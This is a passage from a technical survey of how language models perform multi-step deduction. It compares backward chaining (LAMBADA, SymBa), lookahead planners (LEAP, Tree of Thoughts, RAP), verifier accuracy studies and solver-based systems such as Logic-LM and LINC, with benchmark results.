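Kazemi and colleagues proposed working backward instead. In their system, LAMBADA, an ordinary program runs a backward-chaining search and calls a language model for four tasks:

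1. Fact check finds the fact most relevant to the goal and decides whether it proves the goal, contradicts it or does neither. If it does neither, the program removes that fact and tries once more.
2. Rule selection works out what each rule concludes, then picks every rule whose conclusion matches the goal, whether or not either contains "not".
3. Goal decomposition turns the conditions of a chosen rule into sub-goals.
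4. Sign agreement compares the rule's conclusion with the goal. If both are positive or both are negative, proving the sub-goals proves the goal. If one is positive and the other negative, it disproves the goal.

The program first checks the goal against the facts. If they don't settle it, the program selects rules and tries the shortest first, since it probably has the fewest conditions. It then applies the whole procedure to each of the rule's sub-goals, with the depth limit reduced by one. The search is depth-first, so it follows one rule as far as it can before trying another. If a sub-goal fails, the program abandons that rule. If every rule fails or the program reaches the depth limit, it returns "Unknown". This gives the system a natural stopping point, which selection-inference lacked.

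The following example uses all four tasks. It adds a PrOntoQA-style distractor, "Every zumpus is not bright", to the wumpus theory and sets the depth limit to three. The only fact, "Max is a wumpus", doesn't establish whether Max is bright. Rule selection should return two rules, the one about zumpuses and the one about lempuses. If the program tries the zumpus rule first, its sub-goal is "Max is a zumpus". This matches no fact and no rule's conclusion, so the program abandons it and tries the lempus rule.

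The new sub-goal, "Max is a lempus", leads to "Max is a rompus" and then to "Max is a wumpus". The depth limit is now zero, but the program still runs a fact check before stopping, and the check succeeds. The program then goes back through the three rules and, because each conclusion has the same sign as its goal, reports that Max is bright. If Max had turned out to be a zumpus, sign agreement would have made the result "disproved".

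LAMBADA also stores its results so that it doesn't have to prove the same sub-goal twice. A search can go in a circle, so the program keeps a list of the sub-goals on the current path and stops a branch when one repeats. For example, an attempt to prove that Fiona is round might lead, several rules later, back to the sub-goal that Fiona is round.

With PaLM 540B, LAMBADA gave more correct answers than chain of thought or selection-inference, especially on problems that need many deduction steps, and it needed fewer model calls than selection-inference.

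### Direction alone was not enough

Kazemi and colleagues tested a simpler alternative, a single chain written backward, by giving the model worked examples whose proofs ran from the goal to the facts. The model got about as many labels right as it did with forward chains, but a much smaller share of its proofs were correct. The researchers concluded that the separate modules were necessary.

A backward chain is harder for the model to write because it must choose "Max is a zumpus" or "Max is a lempus" as a sub-goal before establishing whether either can be proved. In LAMBADA, the program stores the untried rule and returns to it, but in a single chain the model has to do this itself.

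Kazemi and colleagues also tested each module alone on about 100 ProofWriter examples. Rule selection was the least accurate, followed by goal decomposition. Fact check was right 94% of the time with one attempt and almost always with two, and sign agreement was nearly perfect. When they replaced PaLM 540B with the 62-billion-parameter version, rule selection and fact check, which both have to compare the goal with many sentences at once, became much less accurate, while the other two modules lost little accuracy. With eight billion parameters, every module did much worse, and some were close to chance.

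They argued from this that how finely to divide a problem depends on the model. A small model may need even finer steps, such as comparing the goal with one rule at a time, but a stronger model could handle larger steps. If they are right, the advantage of separate calls should shrink as models improve.

### Gaps in the backward search

LAMBADA leaves out parts of the standard backward-chaining algorithm. *SymBa* (Lee and Hwang, 2024) gives an example from a test of family relationships. The goal is to prove that Danielle is Harry's niece, which requires her to be the daughter of one of Harry's siblings. LAMBADA finds that Danielle is Dale's daughter and, separately, that Harry is Kenneth's brother, then treats the goal as proved without checking that the parent and the sibling are the same person. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter rarely expose this weakness because their proofs usually concern only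 one individual.

Negation caused more trouble on ProofWriter itself. With GPT-4 Turbo, LAMBADA was right on 98.2% of goals that had no proof either way, 73.2% of those whose proofs contained no negation, and 4.7% of those whose proofs contained one. Suppose the only relevant rule is that young and round things are cold, and the goal is to prove that Bob is not cold. Under the closed-world assumption, it is enough to show that Bob fails one of the two conditions, but LAMBADA requires every sub-goal in a list to hold. Kazemi and colleagues had used the open-world version of ProofWriter, where failing a condition doesn't prove that Bob is not cold, so the problem was less clear in their results.

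Lee and Hwang moved more of the work into the program. In their system, SymBa, a conventional logic solver draws every conclusion, and the language model only supplies facts and rules from the text. The solver starts with an empty database. When it can't prove the goal, it calls the language model to find a fact or rule that might help and translate it into formal notation. The solver checks that the result fits the goal, adds it to the database and tries again.

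With GPT-4 Turbo, SymBa scored 79.8% on ProofWriter and LAMBADA scored 69.7%. On PrOntoQA, which has simpler proofs, they scored nearly the same, at 96.3% and 96.0%. The value of a complete search depends heavily on the problems. When Lee and Hwang switched off the solver's backtracking, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 69.8% on the family problems, but only from 79.8% to 76.3% on ProofWriter.

### Tests on stronger models

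He and Roy repeated the comparison on three models from 2024, using five sets of logic problems, including ProofWriter and a harder variant of PrOntoQA. They measured proof accuracy by checking each proof by hand. Their own system, LogicTree, is in the last row.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 51.2% | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Selection-inference | 55.8% | 70.4% | 70.6% |
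| LAMBADA | 65.5% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| LogicTree | 75.7% | 95.6% | 93.2% |

Selection-inference still helped the weakest model but slightly hurt the two stronger ones. LAMBADA's lead over chain of thought also narrowed, from 14 points on GPT-4o-mini to between seven and ten on the others. Both results fit the argument that stronger models have less need for a task to be split into separate calls, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

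Like selection-inference, LogicTree reasons forward from the facts, but its program controls the process much more tightly. It takes one fact, asks the model which rules that fact could trigger, and tries those rules one at a time. If a rule needs a second fact, another call looks for it among the stored facts. The program saves each new conclusion, treats any repeat as a dead end, and goes back to try the next rule. It doesn't look ahead, so on the wumpus problem it might go from "tumpus" to "yumpus" and find nothing further, but it can then return to "rompus" and continue the proof.

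The program also decides which rules to try first, by counting the words they share with the goal. On ProofWriter, this cut the average search with GPT-4o from 47.0 steps to 23.5. When the language model ranked the facts and rules instead, the search averaged 30.6 steps and slightly fewer proofs were correct. But word overlap wouldn't help at Max's first fork, because neither the tumpus rule nor the rompus rule contains the word "bright".

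He and Roy included two early reasoning models that worked without separate calls for selecting facts and drawing conclusions. The margins they report imply scores of about 88% for o3-mini and 84.5% for o1-mini. Both scored higher than LAMBADA did with any of the three general models, but lower than LogicTree did with GPT-4o. So by early 2025, a reasoning model using a single chain of thought could outperform the best-known backward-chaining system of 2022, but an ordinary model in a better-designed system could still outperform the reasoning model.

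The evidence for working backward is mixed. On ProofWriter, He and Roy found that LAMBADA chose relevant premises more accurately than a forward tree search did, but drew less accurate conclusions from them. They suggest this may be because models have mostly read text that runs from premises to conclusions. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from working backward. Its system translates the clearest sentences into logic, starts from the goal, and checks each step. With GPT-4, it scored 89.4% on ProofWriter, compared with 81.2% for a version that kept the checks but reasoned forward in a chain of thought. The average gain across five test sets was 5.7 points.

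On PrOntoQA, stronger models had almost no room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.57% with an ordinary chain of thought and 99.72% with the backward system.

Training may also remove the weakness that Kazemi and colleagues found in backward chains. *Constructing Reverse Thinking* (2026) describes a model trained to reason backward within its own chain when that suits the problem. The model became more accurate on several mathematics tests and wrote shorter answers. Mathematics problems differ from deduction over a stated theory, but the result suggests that the poor backward proofs of 2022 were due more to the model's training than to backward reasoning itself.

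Models working alone still struggle with much longer proofs. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight reasoning models on problems written in Prolog, a programming language based on backward chaining. The best, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% accuracy at a depth of 20, and most of the others were no better than chance beyond a depth of ten. OpenAI has released stronger models since. These depths are also far greater than the five hops in the problems for which selection-inference and LAMBADA became known, and the original complaint that models handle single steps better than long sequences applies fairly strongly there.

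*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) responds to that complaint with an even stricter division of labour. Its problems state who is whose parent and ask whether one person is another's ancestor. A language model reads each sentence, and a separate component, trained only on yes-or-no answers, chains the facts together. That component receives only the model's reading of each sentence and which name came first, not the wording itself. It was trained on problems with at most 16 statements and tested on problems with up to 1,000.

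## The case for looking ahead before each step

LogicTree can back out of the tumpus branch, but only after going down it. An explicit planner simulates a few steps along each branch before choosing one. Chess programs pick moves in much the same way, by working through possible replies and counter-replies.

Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to deduction in a system called LEAP. They claim that planning also makes reasoning easier to interpret, because LEAP's simulations of later steps show what it predicted would follow from the facts it picked.

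### How LEAP scores a step

LEAP uses three models. The selection model takes the theory and the goal as input and assigns a probability, p_sel, to each pair of sentences it might use next. The deduction model receives only the chosen pair and generates possible conclusions, each with a probability, p_ded. The verification model, or verifier, takes one conclusion and the goal and estimates the probability, p_ver, that the conclusion establishes the goal.

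In the main version, the selection and deduction models were copies of Google's T5 language model with only 60 million parameters each. The verifier was a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It held most of the system's parameters, which totaled about a billion.

The proof score, f, is the highest verifier score of any conclusion in the proof:

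f = max over n of p_ver(goal | conclusion n)

If the three conclusions about Max score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.97, then f is 0.97. LEAP uses f as its degree of belief that the theory proves the goal.

The program keeps a buffer of up to B partial proofs, each with a running score that is separate from f. Without planning, the running score is the sum of the log probabilities of the selections and conclusions so far, so the program keeps whatever the two small models find most likely. With planning, each selection s contributes u and each conclusion y contributes v:

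u = log p_sel(s) + α × (highest log p_ver in the roll-out)

v = log p_ded(y) + β × (highest log p_ver in the roll-out)

The weights α and β determine how much the simulated future counts. One round then works as follows:

1. For each partial proof in the buffer, the selection model proposes its B most probable pairs of sentences.
2. The program runs a roll-out for each pair. It draws a conclusion and continues for D more steps of selection and deduction, always taking the most probable option.
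3. The verifier compares the conclusions in each roll-out with the goal, and the highest score goes into u. The program keeps the B extended proofs with the best running scores and discards the simulated conclusions.
4. The deduction model proposes B conclusions for each remaining proof. The program runs a roll-out for each of them, calculates v, and again keeps the best B proofs. This time it adds the new conclusions to the theories of the proofs it keeps.

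The program returns the proof with the highest f after a maximum number of rounds, which was 20 in the experiments. Zhao and colleagues set B to five and used roll-outs of three steps for selections and two steps for conclusions.

Another version of LEAP used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that didn't provide the probabilities LEAP needed. This version set those terms to zero, so the roll-outs alone determined the ranking. It did better than chain-of-thought prompting on PrOntoQA.

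### The wumpus fork

Suppose LEAP has to choose between "Max is a tumpus" and "Max is a rompus", and the deduction model prefers the first. The program rolls out two steps from each. After "tumpus" it might get "yumpus" and then, with nothing left on that branch, "rompus". Neither has anything to do with being bright. After "rompus" it gets "lempus" and then "bright". With β at 0.5 and natural logarithms, the scores might be:

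| Conclusion | Model's probability | Best verifier score in the roll-out | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max is a tumpus | 0.6 | 0.05 | ln 0.6 + 0.5 × ln 0.05 = −2.01 |
| Max is a rompus | 0.4 | 0.95 | ln 0.4 + 0.5 × ln 0.95 = −0.94 |

Without the roll-outs, "tumpus" would rank first. With them, "rompus" does.

This works only if the roll-out gets as far as "Max is bright". The verifier's input doesn't include the theory, and so leaves out the rule that lempuses are bright, which means "Max is a lempus" should get a low score. When the theory uses ordinary words, a roll-out can stop short of the goal and still score fairly high. If the goal is that eagles are carnivores, for example, the conclusion that eagles only eat animals is already close to it in meaning.

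The example treats the fork as a choice between conclusions to keep the arithmetic simple. LEAP selects two sentences at a time, so it would actually choose between the tumpus rule and the rompus rule at the selection step. Zhao and colleagues set the weight to 10 for that step. With a weight of 0.5, the verifier has to score the rompus roll-out more than 2.25 times as high as the tumpus roll-out to overturn a preference of 60 to 40. With a weight of 10, a score 5% higher is enough, so a small error by the verifier can change the direction of the proof.

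### A planner that fools its own verifier

Zhao and colleagues tested LEAP on EntailmentBank, whose science questions come with human-written proofs. They gave each theory a second goal, taken from another problem, that it could not prove. To make these goals hard to reject, they trained a T5 model to generate goals for theories and, for each theory, picked the goal from another problem that the model scored as most plausible.

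LEAP classifies a goal as provable if its proof score f reaches a threshold. Zhao and colleagues varied the threshold from 0 to 1 and measured the area under the accuracy curve, separately for provable and unprovable goals. The last column below gives the AUROC, the chance that a random provable goal gets a higher proof score than a random unprovable one.

| Version of LEAP | Provable goals | Unprovable goals | AUROC |
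|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Planning | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Planning, retrained verifier | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Averaging accuracy over all thresholds amounts to averaging the proof scores. So planning raised the mean score from 0.42 to 0.86 for provable goals and from 0.22 to 0.46 for unprovable ones.

The planner searches for whatever the verifier scores highly. This is often a real proof when the goal is provable, but when the goal is unprovable, any high score is a mistake by the verifier. For instance, the verifier might accept a conclusion because it shares many words with the goal. Zhao and colleagues call this problem model exploitation. LEAP is especially prone to it because the verifier both guides the search and decides at the end whether the search succeeded.

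However, the fall from 0.78 to 0.54 makes planning look worse than it was. Without planning, LEAP could barely tell provable goals from unprovable ones, and its AUROC was close to 0.5, the level of chance. With planning, it ranked a provable goal above an unprovable one 87% of the time, and a higher threshold would have removed some of the false positives.

A smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which varied the buffer size B, fits the same explanation. Increasing B raised accuracy slightly on provable goals and lowered it on unprovable ones, while decreasing B did the opposite. With more candidates, the planner had more chances both to find a proof and to make a mistake.

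In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) argues that estimating how promising a partial solution is should be kept separate from testing whether a solution is complete and valid. Systems of this kind often merge the two. A rough estimate can still be useful for search, but an inaccurate final test accepts wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues separated these tasks in their PrOntoQA experiments by having GPT-3.5 read the finished proof and decide whether it established the goal. They did this to avoid choosing a threshold.

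### Retraining the verifier

Their remedy for exploitation was to train the verifier on the mistakes that the planner had found. They took a theory from the training set, paired it with a goal from another problem, and let the planner search for a proof. Any high score along the way was a mistake. They then picked one conclusion from this false proof and one from a correct human-written proof of a provable goal, and adjusted the verifier to reduce this loss:

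ℓ = log [ p_false / (p_false + p_true) ]

p_false is the verifier's score for the conclusion from the false proof, and p_true is its score for the conclusion from the correct one. If p_false is 0.6 and p_true is 0.9, the fraction in brackets is 0.4. Cutting p_false to 0.1 lowers the fraction to 0.1, which is what the training is meant to do.

But the fraction depends only on the ratio of the two scores. Scores of 0.01 and 0.09 also give 0.1, so the verifier can reduce the loss without learning to recognise good proofs, as long as its scores for bad ones fall faster. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second term, a regularizer, which penalises the verifier for moving its scores on correct proofs away from the original ones. If p₀ is the original verifier's score for the correct conclusion, the penalty is:

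Ω = −p₀ log p_true − (1 − p₀) log(1 − p_true)

This is smallest when p_true equals p₀. The original verifier already did well on provable goals, so its scores there were worth preserving.

With both terms, accuracy on unprovable goals rose to 0.82, slightly better than before planning, and accuracy on provable goals didn't fall. Without the regularizer, the AUROC was only 0.79, worse than planning with the original verifier. Accuracy fell to 0.68 on provable goals and recovered only to 0.65 on unprovable ones. The verifier also lost much of its general ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on MNLI, the dataset DeBERTa had been trained on for this task, was 62.0%, compared with 91.7% originally and 91.4% with the regularizer.

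Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier of the kind that Clark and colleagues introduced, with a similar number of adjustable parameters to their planning system. It labels a goal provable or not without writing a proof that a reader could inspect, and it had an AUROC of 0.90. Planning scored lower than that with the original verifier and higher with the retrained one, so its extra work improved accuracy on this test only after the retraining.

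Planning also added less when the other two models were stronger. With T5 models of 220 million parameters, planning alone raised the AUROC by 18 points, from 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 31 points with the smaller models. With the retrained verifier, the AUROC was 0.94.

The retraining corrects mistakes that one planner found in one verifier. A different planner or a longer search could find others. Zhao and colleagues suggest continuing the process by retraining the selection and deduction models in response to the new verifier, but they didn't test this.

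### Tree of Thoughts

LEAP needs a separate model trained to recognise a proof. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked whether a general model could evaluate its own steps instead. Their method, *Tree of Thoughts*, treats a problem as a tree of partial solutions. Each node contains the problem and the steps, or "thoughts", written so far. A thought can be an equation, a word in a crossword or a paragraph, depending on the task.

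The model uses separate prompts to propose several possible next thoughts and to evaluate the resulting partial solutions, either by rating each one or by voting for the best. An ordinary program runs the search. It can search breadth-first, keeping a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each level, or depth-first, following the most promising one until the model rates it hopeless and then backing up.

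For the wumpus problem, the model might propose "Max is a tumpus" and "Max is a rompus", then rate each one's chance of leading to "bright" as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". With a breadth of two, the search would keep both branches regardless of their ratings.

Much of the evidence comes from the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can make 24 through 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. Yao and colleagues gave 100 fairly hard games to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. It solved 4% with a chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts when the program kept five partial solutions at each level. It still solved 45% when the program kept only one, so most of the improvement came from proposing several steps and rating them.

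The rating prompt encouraged a little lookahead. Given 5, 5 and 14, the model could try 5 + 5 + 14 and see that it makes 24. Given 1, 2 and 3, it could judge that the numbers were too small. Lookahead suits this game because about 60% of the chains of thought could no longer reach 24 after the first equation.

Crosswords were harder to judge. Depth-first search on five-by-five puzzles got 60% of words right, against 15.6% for chain of thought, and solved four of the 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct entry impossible because it didn't recognize the word. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling. When Yao and colleagues kept the branches that GPT-4 rated impossible, the search found correct solutions to three puzzles it had missed before, but it did worse overall because it spent time on hopeless branches. LEAP's verifier had the opposite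 problem of accepting too much, which led to false proofs.

Tree of Thoughts added little where GPT-4 was already strong. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA.

### RAP

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested deduction from a stated theory in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. Their system, RAP (Reasoning via Planning), separates states from actions. In the wumpus problem, the state is the fact currently in focus, such as "Max is a wumpus", and an action is the choice of a rule. The language model proposes actions and, under another prompt, acts as a "world model" that predicts the state an action leads to. If the action is to choose "Every wumpus is a rompus", the next state should be "Max is a rompus".

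The same model scores the steps. On deduction problems, the program prompts the model to judge whether a step is correct and uses the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward.

RAP explores with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. In each iteration, the program follows the existing tree down to a leaf and adds several possible next steps. It then runs a roll-out from there to the end of a chain, taking the step with the highest immediate reward each time. Finally, it goes back up the path and updates the value, Q, of every step on it, using the rewards that came after. At a fork, it picks the branch with the highest value of

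Q + w × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of times it has visited the fork, n is the number of times it has taken that branch, and w sets the importance of exploring. Suppose the program has been at Max's fork four times. It took the tumpus branch three times, for a Q of 0.6, and the rompus branch once, for a Q of 0.5. With w at 1, the tumpus branch scores 1.28 and the rompus branch 1.68, so the program tries "rompus" next even though its value so far is lower. LEAP has no such mechanism. Once a partial proof drops out of its buffer, it doesn't come back.

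A good verifier should also answer "Yes" to "Max is a tumpus", because the step is valid. RAP's roll-outs therefore need to reach the dead end and send the low rewards back to the fork.

Hao and colleagues ran RAP with LLaMA-33B, a mid-sized Meta model, on 500 PrOntoQA problems of three to five hops. With 20 iterations, RAP got 94.2% of labels and 78.8% of proofs right. Chain of thought got 87.8% and 64.8%, and a vote over 20 chains raised its label accuracy only to 89.8%. Because the problems used real categories, a model could rely partly on facts from its training data, so the 14-point gain in correct proofs is better evidence than the gain in label accuracy.

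RAP's gains were much larger in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks in a given order. On problems that need four moves, LLaMA-33B succeeded 2% of the time with a chain of thought and 88% with RAP. The reward in Blocksworld came partly from counting how many of the goal's conditions the predicted arrangement met. This count measures progress far more directly than asking a model whether a step is correct, and PrOntoQA has no similar measure at the first point where the reasoning can branch.

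| System | What it searches | What scores a step | How it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | A buffer of partial proofs | A separate model trained to judge entailment | Roll-outs of two or three steps |
| Tree of Thoughts | A tree of partial solutions | The same model, asked to rate or vote | Quick trials inside the rating |
| RAP | A tree of states linked by actions | The same model, by its probability of "Yes" (plus other rewards on some tasks) | Repeated roll-outs to the end of a chain |

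### How accurate a verifier must be

All three systems date from 2023, and current models would do far better on the same problems without help. Whether a verifier can be good enough to make search worthwhile is a more lasting question. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tried to quantify how good the verifier must be.

One study compared tree search with re-ranking, a much simpler method in which the model writes several complete solutions and a verifier picks the best. The model had to write database queries, and short programs to solve grade-school maths problems. The researchers first used a simulated verifier so that they could control its accuracy. It scored each solution using the correct answer, but reversed the score with a fixed probability. When this verifier was at most 80% accurate, tree search did consistently worse than re-ranking.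 At 90%, tree search improved sharply and outperformed re-ranking.

Real verifiers mostly fell short of that. Given one correct and one wrong query from Spider, a collection of database questions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the correct one 76.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 67.0% of the time. On the maths problems GPT-4 Turbo reached 93.8%, but Chen, White and colleagues considered it too expensive to use in the full search. Running each query and showing GPT-3.5 the result raised its accuracy on Spider to 90.0%. Even then, search didn't help:

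| Verifier | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5, shown the query's result | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, shown the query's result | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 71.0% | 76.2% |

So a verifier with 90% accuracy doesn't guarantee a successful search. The simulated verifier made its errors at random, whereas a real one tends to be wrong about particular kinds of solution, and a search can keep returning to them. Chen, White and colleagues also measured the 90.0% on a fixed set of queries, but a verifier has to score new ones during a search. When they examined cases where re-ranking had succeeded and tree search had failed, they attributed at least half to the verifier scoring a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search continued from it and explored little else.

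Their tree search was very slow because it completed each partial program before scoring it. They considered scoring the partial programs directly, but the models struggled to do this in early trials. This supports looking ahead, since simulating the rest of a solution, as roll-outs do in LEAP, gives the verifier something easier to judge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that the model proposing the steps matters more than the model verifying them. They tested Llama and Gemma models on the Game of 24 and on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, replacing either the proposer or the verifier with a simulated one of known accuracy. A larger proposer helped a great deal, but a larger verifier helped very little because models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters judged steps about equally well.

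The two results are compatible. In both studies, more accurate simulated verifiers gave better results, but Chen, Wang and colleagues found that choosing a bigger model was a poor way to get a more accurate verifier. On the truth-teller puzzles, which are closer to deduction from a theory, Tree of Thoughts was often worse than a plain chain of thought and beat it only with a highly accurate verifier. They think this is because the puzzles offer few options at each step, so a single chain has a reasonable chance of reaching the answer. The same would be true of a PrOntoQA fork with two branches. Search could help much more in the Game of 24, which has dozens of possible first moves.

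*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from early 2026, still lists the 90% figure as the requirement for Monte Carlo tree search. But neither of the 2024 studies tested proofs like those in PrOntoQA, so the threshold for multi-step deduction could be different.

### Why a wider search can do worse

A larger search probably won't make up for a weak verifier, because scoring more bad steps creates more chances for error. If a verifier wrongly gives a very high score to one bad step in 20, independently each time, the chance that at least one of five bad steps gets such a score is 23%. For 25 bad steps, roughly the number of extended proofs that LEAP compares at each step, the chance is 72%. Since the program picks the highest score, it becomes more likely to pick a mistake as the search grows.

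*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that, with a single sample, search guided by a verifier that scores each step did over 20% better than ordinary sampling, but this advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. When the verifier was instead trained to predict whether a partial solution would end in the right answer, ordinary sampling caught up with the search at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. The search fell further behind on harder problems, where planning is supposed to help most.

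*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, a 2026 paper on beam search, reports that a wider beam can give worse results because of overestimation bias, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to be too high. The paper also notes that a wider beam can require much more computation, because the number of verifier scores needed at each step grows with the square of the beam's width.

Keeping several candidates gives some protection. According to *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026), a search that keeps only the top candidate can lose the right path when a single bad one is overrated, while a beam of width w can tolerate up to about w overrated paths. The risk still accumulates with each step. Monte Carlo tree search can help if it separates good steps from bad ones more clearly or makes the scores less noisy, but it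 still amplifies any remaining chance of overrating by repeatedly choosing the highest score. Judging by its title, the paper's remedy is to improve the verifier, as Zhao and colleagues did.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tree search works best when the final answer can be checked reliably, for example against a numerical solution or a program's tests. It reports typical gains of 10 to 40% over a single greedy answer in such cases. Only some deduction problems allow such a check. Once the sentences are in logical notation, a program can exactly check a proof that Max is bright. For the looser inferences in EntailmentBank, which no program can settle, a planner has to rely on a model's judgement.

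## The case for leaving the search to an ordinary program

Once someone has written the six sentences of the wumpus problem as formulas, a theorem prover (a program that finds proofs by exact rules) can search both branches almost instantly, so it hardly matters which one it tries first. People who favour this approach want the language model to read the problem and an exact program to do the deduction. SymBa already works partly this way: its solver calls a model to supply facts and rules as they are needed. In the simpler version, the model translates the whole problem into formulas at the start.

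### From sentences to formulas

The prompt tells the model to define a predicate for each category or property, then write a formula for each sentence and one for the question. For Max, the result should be:

- wumpus(max)
- ∀x (wumpus(x) → tumpus(x))
- ∀x (wumpus(x) → rompus(x))
- ∀x (tumpus(x) → yumpus(x))
- ∀x (rompus(x) → lempus(x))
- ∀x (lempus(x) → bright(x))
- Query: bright(max)

The prover adds the opposite of the query, "Max is not bright", and looks for a contradiction. If Max is not bright, he is not a lempus, so he is not a rompus, so he is not a wumpus. That contradicts the first formula, so the query is true. If the prover found no contradiction, it would try again with "Max is bright", and a contradiction there would make the query false. If both statements are consistent with the theory, the answer is Unknown. A prover can run forever on some problems in first-order logic,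 but not on theories as simple as this one.

A Prolog interpreter would instead chain backward from bright(max), much as LAMBADA does, but without calling a model at each step. Either kind of program can report the steps it used as a proof of the answer. The proof is valid for the formulas even if they mistranslate the English.

### Logic-LM and LINC

Two systems from 2023 made this approach well known. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, paired each type of problem with a suitable solver. They used a logic-programming engine for PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, and a theorem prover called Prover9 for FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems in more natural English. Other solvers handled LogicalDeduction, which asks for the order of a row of objects, and AR-LSAT, which comes from law-school admission tests. When a translation wouldn't run, the system fell back on chain of thought.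 These are the results with GPT-4:

| Test set | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

On PrOntoQA every translation ran, yet one answer in six was wrong. The solver only works out what the formulas imply, so the formulas were probably wrong. Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the model for correction. On FOLIO this raised the share of runnable translations to 85.8%, but their accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can identify a missing bracket but not a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning.

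*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had the model translate each problem into logical formulas ten times, ran every translation through the theorem prover Prover9 and took the most common answer. With GPT-4, this method scored 98.3% on ProofWriter, 26 points above chain of thought, and its accuracy stayed close to perfect at every proof depth up to five. When the model wrote the formulas and then worked out the answer itself, it did no better than when it answered directly, so the improvement came from the prover rather than the formal notation.

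On FOLIO, LINC and chain of thought were about equally accurate with GPT-4, at 72.5% and 75.3%, but they made different mistakes. At least one of them failed on 74 problems, but both failed on only 21, and most of those 21 were ambiguous or faulty. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But LINC correctly settled only 60% of the goals that were true or false, while chain of thought settled 75%.

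LINC missed many of these goals because translation tends to lose information. In one example, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read the book *Walden*. The model's formulas omitted the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge and answered "Uncertain". A missing premise can block a proof but seldom produces a false one.

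### Checking instead of translating

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, think that using models only as translators wastes the knowledge they contain. They suggest that the model propose a complete solution and an outside program test it. If the solution fails, the program returns criticisms and the model tries again. In the Max example, the model would write a proof, and the checker might report that nothing in the theory supports "every tumpus is a lempus". Any proof that passes is correct by the checker's standard, but the model may never write one that passes. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) lets a human expert do the checking instead.

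They insist on an outside checker because GPT-4 judged its own work badly. When it criticised its own solutions to graph-colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours, it did worse than when it gave a single answer. It often failed to recognise a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar point about Tree of Thoughts. Simple arithmetic can check a solution to the Game of 24, and in their experiments the model's own criticisms were often wrong.

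They also claimed that language models cannot plan or verify by themselves. They based this on models of the GPT-4 generation, and it no longer holds for short deductions, since current models solve the standard test sets almost perfectly. The case for an outside check doesn't depend on that claim. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that o1 still produced incoherent plans for most problems that had no solution. In one domain, the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini reached 97% when given up to 50 rounds with an outside verifier.

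For deduction, though, a checking program needs the theory in formal notation before it can test a step. This approach therefore still requires translation, although an expert could write the formulas once and reuse them for many goals.

### What a solver adds to recent models

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models…*, repeated the comparison with newer models, without the voting and corrections that earlier systems relied on. Each model had one attempt at a chain of thought and one at a translation. If the translation didn't run, the program guessed. The problems were the five-hop sets from ProofWriter and PrOntoQA and the ordering puzzles from LogicalDeduction. Each cell gives accuracy with chain of thought, then with a solver.

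| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 99.7% → 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9% → 98.6% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% → 98.7% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% → 95.0% | 95.6% → 97.6% | 86.3% → 96.0% |
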